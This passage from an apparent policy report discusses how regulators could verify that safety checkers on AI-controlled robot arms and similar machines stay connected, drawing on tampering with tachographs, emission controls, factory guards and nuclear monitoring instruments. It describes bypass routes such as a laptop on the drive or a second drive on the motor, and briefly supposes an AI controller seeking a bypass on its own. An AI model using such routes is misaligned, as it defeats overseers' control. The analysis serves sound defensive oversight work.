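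Enforcement has since weakened. Newswav's *DOJ ends its crackdown on drivers who remove diesel emissions controls* reports that the federal government has ended its criminal cases against people who remove emission controls, and that prosecutors have dropped existing charges. Authorities said they would still pursue civil lawsuits and financial penalties, but an owner now risks less by tampering with a truck or its computer.

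### Guards on factory machines

A factory machine with dangerous moving parts often has a guard door with an interlock switch. When the door opens, the switch breaks the machine's stop circuit and the machine stops. Robot cells usually have such doors, so owners of robot arms probably have some already. The switch generally doesn't report to anybody outside the factory. People defeat it by making it respond as if the door were closed, so the machine runs with the door open.

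The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) has studied how often people manipulate protective devices. According to DGUV, its predecessor surveyed metalworking firms in 2004 and 2005, and its own research institute surveyed all industries online between late 2019 and summer 2022. The questionnaire from the first survey, which DGUV published, asked respondents what percentage of protective devices they thought were permanently manipulated.

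EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports that more than a quarter of machines in the newer survey had manipulated protective devices, some permanently. The institute linked the practice to around 10,000 injuries a year, some fatal, and found that company management mostly tolerated it.

These results come from a questionnaire that took less than five minutes, not from machine inspections. According to DGUV, most of the 839 participants were reached through trade fairs, seminars, trade journals and social media. Safety specialists who see a lot of manipulation may have been more willing to answer. The true share could be well below a quarter, but it would have to be very far below a quarter for manipulation to count as rare.

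Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, blames most manipulation of protective devices on their design. If a guard makes it difficult or impossible to set up the machine, clear a fault or clean it, workers come to see the guard as harassment. Most people at an affected machine know about the manipulation, but few feel in greater danger, according to DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021). Experts quoted there attribute about a quarter of all machine accidents to such manipulation.

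The elbow's checker would probably cause trouble during maintenance. Suppose a technician has to move the joint to 100 degrees to reach a worn bearing. If the checker blocks the move while production is stopped, the technician will be tempted to bypass it by connecting a laptop to the drive, and might leave the cable in place for next time. A better design would offer a signed maintenance rule that allows 100 degrees at very low speed for an hour. The regulator would see the change in the rule hash, and the technician wouldn't need a bypass.

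### Unattended instruments in nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It relies partly on instruments that run for long periods without an inspector, inside plants that belong to the party under inspection. These instruments only observe the plant, but the IAEA has the same problem trusting them as the regulator has with the arm.

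In an older count, the IAEA reported over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals. Its newer cameras have tamper-indicating containers and long-lasting batteries. A secure core protects the critical electronics and the optical sensor, and three layers of cryptography protect the data. The cameras sign each measurement as close as possible to its source, so the data passes through little unprotected wiring before it is signed.

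Coram, Hymel and colleagues explain in *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption* that messages need authentication because inspectors can't use them to check what a plant's operator has declared if an adversary can change or insert them. The cryptography works, but managing the keys for many devices in many countries is hard.

Some sensors can't hold their own electronics. Radiation detectors often send a raw signal through 50 metres or more of cable before electronics digitise and sign it, so anyone who alters the signal on the cable can get it signed as genuine. That much cable is hard to inspect, tamper-proof conduit along its whole length is impractical, and some detectors are in places with too much radiation for frequent visits. *Time-Domain Reflectometry for Tamper Indication in Unattended Monitoring Systems for Safeguards* (2014) describes research at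 Pacific Northwest National Laboratory on using reflected pulses to detect this tampering. The same method could monitor the elbow's bus cable.

Sometimes the plant's operator supplies the monitoring equipment, which brings the case very close to a checker that an arm's owner has installed. *Authentication of an Operator-provided Containment and Surveillance (C&S) System* concerns a system of this kind in a field trial in Japan. Protecting and examining every component in the usual way would have been prohibitively expensive. The IAEA therefore combined several cheaper methods:

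- Inspectors examined the installation and checked the software.
- They authenticated the video record.
- The IAEA's own equipment separately recorded when the operator's sensors switched.
- Inspectors triggered the operator's sensors at random moments to see whether the system responded.

The last two would work well for the arm. A regulator could attach its own small sensor beside the owner's and compare the two records, and an inspector could move the elbow by hand and check that the movement appears in the log.

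Seals and protected enclosures also make equipment harder for the operator to repair if both sides use it. The published counts of cameras and seals show how large the system is, but they don't include a tampering rate to compare with the figures for trucks.

### What exposed the tampering?

| Device | Evidence from its own records | Independent evidence | Best figure for tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
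| Tachograph | Motion conflicts, power cuts, failed authentication | An officer's view of the truck, inspection in a workshop | 0.24% of vehicles in one operation (count) |
| Alcohol interlock | Engine running without a passed test | Police stops, including in other cars | None comparable |
| Speed limiter | Depends on the model | Police speed measurements | Too early |
| Emission controls | Fault codes, which imitation signals can suppress | Exhaust tests, sellers' records | At least 15% of certified trucks (estimate) |
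| Machine guards | Usually none | Inspections, accidents | Over 25% of machines (survey) |
| Nuclear instruments | Tamper alarms, failed signatures | Inspector visits, separate recording | None comparable |

A device's own records exposed tampering mainly when they included a measurement that didn't depend on the altered part. The clearest example is the tachograph, where encrypting the cable did nothing against a magnet at the gearbox, but comparing the sensor's readings with a second motion source could reveal the tampering. The interlock's log works the same way when it compares engine activity with the breath tests. Once imitation signals have replaced a diesel engine's sensors, its computer has no independent measurement to check them against. Sellers' records revealed the scale of that problem.

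The three figures can hardly be compared because they come from such different methods. Police counted what they could find at the roadside, EPA counted sales, and DGUV asked people for their views. If EPA had relied on a week of roadside checks under trucks, its figure would probably have been much lower. The tachograph has the best protection and by far the lowest rate, but given these differences, that is almost no evidence that technical strength matters most.

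Comparing machines within one industry is more informative. Interlock switches on factory guards are broadly similar, yet workers bypass the ones that get in their way, which suggests that motive predicts tampering attempts better than the technology does. The tachograph record is consistent with this, since people kept manipulating the devices after encryption and a second motion source made it harder. The Commission also reasoned that firms with higher wage costs would have more incentive to break the driving rules, but it had no data to test this. Better technology still helps by making tampering more expensive and leaving more traces of it, but it doesn't remove the motive.

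### How far the comparison goes

Much of this should carry over to AI-controlled machines. The owner of a robot arm has possession of the device, as a haulier does. A checker that slows production creates the same temptation to bypass it as a guard that blocks a cleaning job, and managers may tolerate a bypass that keeps a line running. A regulator overseeing tens of thousands of arms would also need trained people to read the records, and European governments have struggled to keep such people even for trucks.

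A tachograph can tolerate a disagreement of up to a minute because tiredness builds up over hours, but a robot arm's elbow can pass its limit in under a second. Trucks also travel on public roads, where an officer can watch them, measure their speed or sample their exhaust without the owner's help, while a robot arm works behind a factory wall. The nuclear instruments are therefore the better model, because nuclear inspectors have a right to enter and to install their own equipment.

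The people in these cases also had fairly ordinary motives, such as saving time or money, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what an owner who wants to misuse a DNA synthesizer would do. Even a tampering rate as low as the tachograph's would mean 24 altered machines in every 10,000. That rate is manageable when the machines record driving hours, but a single altered synthesizer could be enough to cause serious harm.

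Finally, with all six kinds of device, the likely attackers were people, and a regulator could reason about what they stood to gain. Unlike a diesel engine, an AI controller might look for a bypass on its own initiative, and the owner might have no motive to tamper and no idea that anything had changed.

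## How should a regulator or operator act on reports, silence and alarms?

Suppose the elbow's checker has sent a passing report every hour for a year and then stops. The factory's internet connection may have failed, a technician may have switched the arm off, or the owner may have disconnected the checker to use the arm without it. The regulator can stop the arm, limit what it may do, or wait.

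Birkholz and colleagues treat a device as noncompliant until an authentic passing result shows otherwise. An arm that sends no report therefore has no current approval, but an immediate stop may still be the wrong response. If every missed report stopped production, a faulty router could shut down a factory. Missed reports still need some consequence, because otherwise an owner could cheat just by unplugging a network cable.

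A graded response to silence avoids both extremes. After an hour, someone phones the factory. After a day, the checker limits the elbow to 10 degrees per second, which cuts its stopping distance from 7.5 degrees to 0.8. After a week, the arm parks until it can report again. The checker has to run this countdown itself, because the regulator can't send commands to an arm it can't reach.

A failed report gives the regulator more information than silence does. A wrong program hash often has an innocent cause, such as an update that the factory installed before the regulator added it to the list of reviewed versions. An invalid signature is less likely to have an innocent cause and deserves a faster response.

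### Permissions that expire

With an *expiring permission*, the actuator works only while fresh approvals keep arriving. The hardware watchdog in RFC 9334 is a small version of this, meant for malware that blocks the reboot needed to install an update. A timer in a protected part of the device forces a reboot unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results. Rebooting the elbow's checker would also produce new hashes, so the next report wouldn't rely on measurements from months ago.

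Tegmark and Omohundro describe a stronger version for graphics processors, which they credit to Anthony Aguirre. The processor works only while it receives a "crypto drip", a steady supply of cryptographic tokens. A regulatory agency could issue tokens to an approved project, which would pass them to its machines. If the tokens expire quickly, the agency can shut everything down by halting the supply. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to dangerous bacteria bred to need a rare chemical, so that they die if they escape from the laboratory.

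For the elbow, the regulator's server could answer each passing report with a signed permission:

permission = Sign*ᵣ*(checker's public key ‖ rule hash ‖ expiry time)

Here *r* is the regulator's signing key. The drive obeys the checker until the expiry time and then brings the joint to a stop. If each permission lasts for time *L* and the arm renews it every *R*, an arm that loses contact keeps running for between *L* − *R* and *L*.

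| Permission lasts | Renewed every | A cut-off arm runs for | Outage an honest arm always survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 seconds | 50–60 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 50–60 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 23–24 hours | 23 hours |
| 7 days | 1 day | 6–7 days | 6 days |

The last two columns rise and fall together, so the regulator can't shorten an owner's unsupervised use without also making arms that haven't been tampered with more vulnerable to network faults. Even the shortest interval is far too long to prevent a single dangerous movement, so preventing one still depends on the fast watchdog between the checker and the drive.

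The drive also needs a clock that the owner can't turn back. Birkholz and colleagues note that many protected environments have no trustworthy clock of their own. A command counter could replace the clock. At one command every 10 milliseconds, a permission for 8.64 million commands would last 24 hours of continuous work. An owner could stretch it over several weeks by using the arm rarely, but couldn't get more movement from it.

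None of this affects a motor that somebody has already wired to bypass the checker. When the permission expires, the original drive stops, but a second drive that doesn't need permission keeps turning the motor. If the checker has been moved to a workbench and still answers attestation requests, it continues to receive valid permissions.

### Machines that can't simply stop

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, contains two relevant design rules. Losing power or a network connection must not create a hazard, so a machine must not drop what it is holding, for example. Remote-controlled mobile machines must stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. A designer who uses expiring permissions has to satisfy both ideas at once, and the right behaviour depends on the machine:

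| Device | When its permission expires | What the regulator gains |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | It finishes the current movement, puts down its load, parks and closes the brake | The checked drive stops |
| DNA synthesizer | It completes the current job and refuses the next one | No new sequences from that machine |
| Cooling pump in a chemical plant | It keeps running within a fixed range and raises an alarm | A reason to send somebody |

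For the pump, the permission gives the regulator almost no direct control, and the response to silence has to be a visit.

Expiring permissions also make the permission server a new target. Anyone who can block the server can hold every arm that depends on it for ransom, although the watchdog in RFC 9334 is meant to free devices held for ransom. If 10,000 arms have 24-hour permissions and the server is down for 30 hours, all of them stop.

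Two independent servers, either of which can issue permissions, would make this harder. An operator could also keep a few emergency extensions. Three 24-hour extensions a year would add at most three days of unapproved use, and the checker could report each one when it reconnected. Longer permissions also help, but they have the drawback shown in the table above.

### Random inspections

Some bypasses cause neither silence nor failed reports, so inspectors also have to visit arms that seem to be in order. Suppose *m* of *N* arms have a bypass and an inspector examines *n* arms chosen at random. The probability of finding at least one bypass is

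1 − C(*N* − *m*, *n*)/C(*N*, *n*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain only honest arms. With 10,000 arms and 500 inspections, the result depends heavily on the number of bypasses:

| Arms with a bypass | Chance of finding at least one | Expected number found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 |
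| 50 | 92% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 |

If 50 arms have bypasses, the regulator will very probably learn that there is a problem but will miss about 47 of them. A sample with no bypasses is fairly good evidence that there aren't 50, but weak evidence that there aren't 10. If even one altered machine is too many, as with DNA synthesizers, the regulator would have to inspect 9,500 of the 10,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

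The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every bypass they see. If they recognise only 70%, the 92% falls to about 83%.

Grouping inspections by factory saves travel but can make them less likely to find bypassed arms. Suppose the 10,000 arms are in 200 factories with 50 arms each, and one owner has bypassed every arm in one factory. If the regulator picks ten factories at random and inspects all 500 arms in them, it has only a 5% chance of picking the right factory. Choosing 500 arms individually restores the 92% chance, but inspectors would have to visit about 185 factories. Inspecting one arm in each of the 200 factories would be certain to include a bypassed arm in this case, with only 200 inspections, but would be much less likely to find a single altered arm in a factory where the others are unaltered.

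### Using alarms to choose where to go

Inspectors can use failed reports, unexplained silence and movements that don't match the checker's log to decide where to start. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 arms have a bypass, and in one month these alarms flag 80% of those 50 and 4% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms with a bypass | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Honest arms | 398 | 9,552 | 9,950 |
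| Total | 438 | 9,562 | 10,000 |

Only about one flagged arm in eleven has a bypass, so a regulator that fined owners based on alarms alone would mostly fine honest ones. But inspecting the 438 flagged arms would uncover 40 bypasses, compared with about two in a random sample of the same size. An alarm is therefore a good reason to inspect an arm, though too weak to justify a penalty, and police use the tachograph's radio link in the same way.

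Before a visit, the regulator could try cheaper checks, such as requesting another report, reading the maintenance record or asking for live video. If these checks dismiss 90% of the false alarms and 5% of the genuine ones, 78 arms remain to be visited, and nearly half of them have a bypass.

The regulator should set aside some inspections for randomly chosen unflagged arms, because some kinds of bypass may never raise an alarm. If all 50 bypasses were dormant second drives that triggered no alarms, visits to flagged arms would find none of them, but 250 random inspections among the unflagged arms would have about a 73% chance of finding at least one. Random inspections also help the regulator estimate how many bypasses the alarms miss, which it can't do by visiting only flagged arms.

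### What European rules require

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers machinery such as robot arms, and its list of safety components includes "logic units to ensure safety functions", which seems to cover a safety checker sold separately.

Its section on protection against corruption comes close to addressing the concerns about the elbow. Connecting another device to a machine must not lead to a hazardous situation, which on a plain reading includes plugging a laptop into a drive. The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and make that information easily available at all times. It must also collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in that software, and in hardware relevant to connecting to or accessing safety-critical software.

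The duty to collect evidence may not cover a second drive connected to the motor's windings, because that involves neither the software nor a component that gives access to the software. The rules on control systems also require them to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by "third parties", a phrase that doesn't obviously include the machine's owner.

Records of interventions and of new versions of safety software must remain available for five years after an upload. Some autonomous machines must also keep data about the decisions of software-based safety systems for one year. Both kinds of record are meant to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. They would help an investigator after an accident or an alarm, but these rules don't require the machine to send regular reports. The Regulation also requires manufacturers to let the user test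 the safety functions where applicable, but it doesn't give a remote regulator this ability.

The Regulation has a stricter rule for autonomous mobile machines. They must have a supervisory function that sends information to a remote person, and they must not operate when that function is inactive. The supervisor may start or move the machine remotely only when the machine's protective devices are operational. This is the closest the Regulation comes to remote verification, but it doesn't require signed evidence, and it doesn't cover a robot arm bolted to the floor.

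Manufacturers asked for a postponement in CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), concerned that companies and authorities might interpret the requirements differently. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, the industry groups wanted the cybersecurity provisions to apply from 11 December 2027 and estimated that compliance would cost over €1 million per platform architecture. They also pointed out that the technical standard on protection against corruption was unfinished. The European Trade Union Confederation objected that companies that hadn't prepared by now wouldn't do so with more time. The Regulation's consolidated text of May 2026 and the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (August 2026) both still give the January date.

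Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, the European Commission has to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The UK government expects few machines to qualify at present, because the AI must affect safety and the machine must belong to a category subject to outside assessment. A manufacturer might argue that its AI controller isn't safety-critical because a conventional checker limits what it can do, but that argument would be sound only while the checker stayed connected.

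The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software products more broadly. Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) explains that products must have cybersecurity appropriate to their risks, no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale, and normally a secure default configuration. Most of the Act becomes mandatory on 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. They must give an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026).

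The manufacturer would have to report criminals exploiting a flaw in the elbow's checker to skip the 90-degree rule, but would probably have nothing to report if an owner connected a second drive, because that exploits no flaw in the product. Neither law appears to require a machine to prove remotely that a safety function is still connected to its actuator. A regulator who wants such proof would need a further rule, perhaps one requiring the machine to sign its record of interventions together with a fresh nonce.

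### A statement that a verifier could sign

RFC 9334 allows an attestation result to be a simple pass or fail, or a fuller set of claims. For an actuator, a simple pass invites the reader to assume too much. A fuller statement about the elbow might read as follows:

| Basis | Statement of 12 March 2027, 09:00, valid for 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Attested | The checker registered to arm 4417 signed a report containing our nonce. Its hashes match the reviewed program and the 90-degree rule. It took those hashes when it last started, on 2 March. |
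| Measured | From 5 to 12 March, the angle from the forearm sensor stayed within 1 degree of the movements in the checker's log. Both records have a gap of 14 minutes on 8 March, which the owner attributes to a power cut. |
| Inspected | On 20 January, our inspector traced the cables and found one source of commands to the drive and one source of current to the motor. The inspector fitted six seals. Nobody has examined them since. |
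| Assumed | Nobody has extracted the checker's key. Nobody has changed the drive, motor, brake or wiring since 20 January. The forearm sensor is still attached to this forearm. |

The statement's signature is new, but its hashes are ten days old and the inspection is 51 days old. A licensing office could set a separate age limit for each, such as one day for the signature, a week for the hashes and a year for the inspection. It could also decide that any repair to the actuation path voids the inspection. Replacing a drive would then invalidate the statement even if every hash still matched.

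An opponent would attack the last row, so that is where more money would help. Extra seals or a visit could replace the assumption about wiring with evidence from inspection, whereas more frequent attestation would only refresh the evidence in the first row.

### Who holds the keys?

Several keys are involved, and they give their holders very different powers.

| Key | Possible holder | What a thief or dishonest holder could do |
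|---|---|---|
| Attestation key | The checker's chip alone | Forge reports for one arm |
| Software update key | The checker's manufacturer | Install an altered checker on many arms |
| Rule-signing key | Regulator and operator together | Raise the elbow's limit |
| Permission key | Regulator or an independent body | Keep unapproved arms running, or withhold permission from all of them |

Birkholz and colleagues note that a manufacturer may generate the attestation key outside the chip and copy it in. The key then exists unencrypted somewhere in the production process, where it may be protected by anything from a secure circuit to the building's locked doors. Generating the key inside the chip avoids the need to copy it.

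An owner can reasonably object to buying a machine that somebody else can switch off, because the holder of the permission key might make a mistake, go out of business or come under political pressure. A regulator can answer that an owner who issues its own permissions isn't subject to any control. One compromise is to divide the key among the regulator, an industry body and an independent organisation so that any two can issue a permission. No single party could then keep an unapproved arm running or stop an approved one.

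### Privacy

Birkholz and colleagues warn that attackers can use attestation reports to find devices with weak firmware versions. The checker should therefore encrypt its reports. Before sending anything, it can also ask the regulator's server to attest to the server's own software. Movement logs are even more sensitive because they could reveal how many parts a factory makes and when its workers take breaks.

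*Direct anonymous attestation* lets a device prove that it belongs to a large group of genuine devices without showing which one it is. It suits phones better than robot arms, because the regulator has to know which arm's checker answered.

The regulator could also protect the owner by giving each arm a random number and keeping the list of factories separate from the reports. A sealed monitor in the factory could compare the movement log with the checker's approvals and send only the mismatches. The full logs would stay on site, where inspectors could examine them after an alarm. Sending only mismatches reveals much less about production, but the regulator then has to trust the monitor as well as the checker.

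### The right to repair

Owners want a local technician to be able to replace a burnt-out drive the same day, with a part from any supplier. Waiting for an inspector could cost them far more than the drive. A regulator has reason to worry about the same repair, because it gives someone with tools and a plausible reason to be there an hour of unsupervised access to the actuation path.

Most ordinary repairs aren't a "substantial modification" under the Machinery Regulation, which defines the term as a change the manufacturer didn't plan that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires certain further protective measures. Fitting an identical drive wouldn't normally qualify. The Regulation also exempts spare safety components that replace identical ones if the machine's original manufacturer supplies them. An independent company's replacement checker isn't exempt, so original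 manufacturers have an advantage in selling this part.

A regulator could allow any qualified technician to repair an arm and require a signed record of the work. The arm could return to service immediately at reduced speed, and at full speed after a movement test and photographs of the connections. Inspectors would then visit a random 20% of repaired arms, and the owners of the rest wouldn't have to wait for an inspector. If a technician left a bypass in five arms, there would be a 67% chance of an inspector visiting at least one of them.
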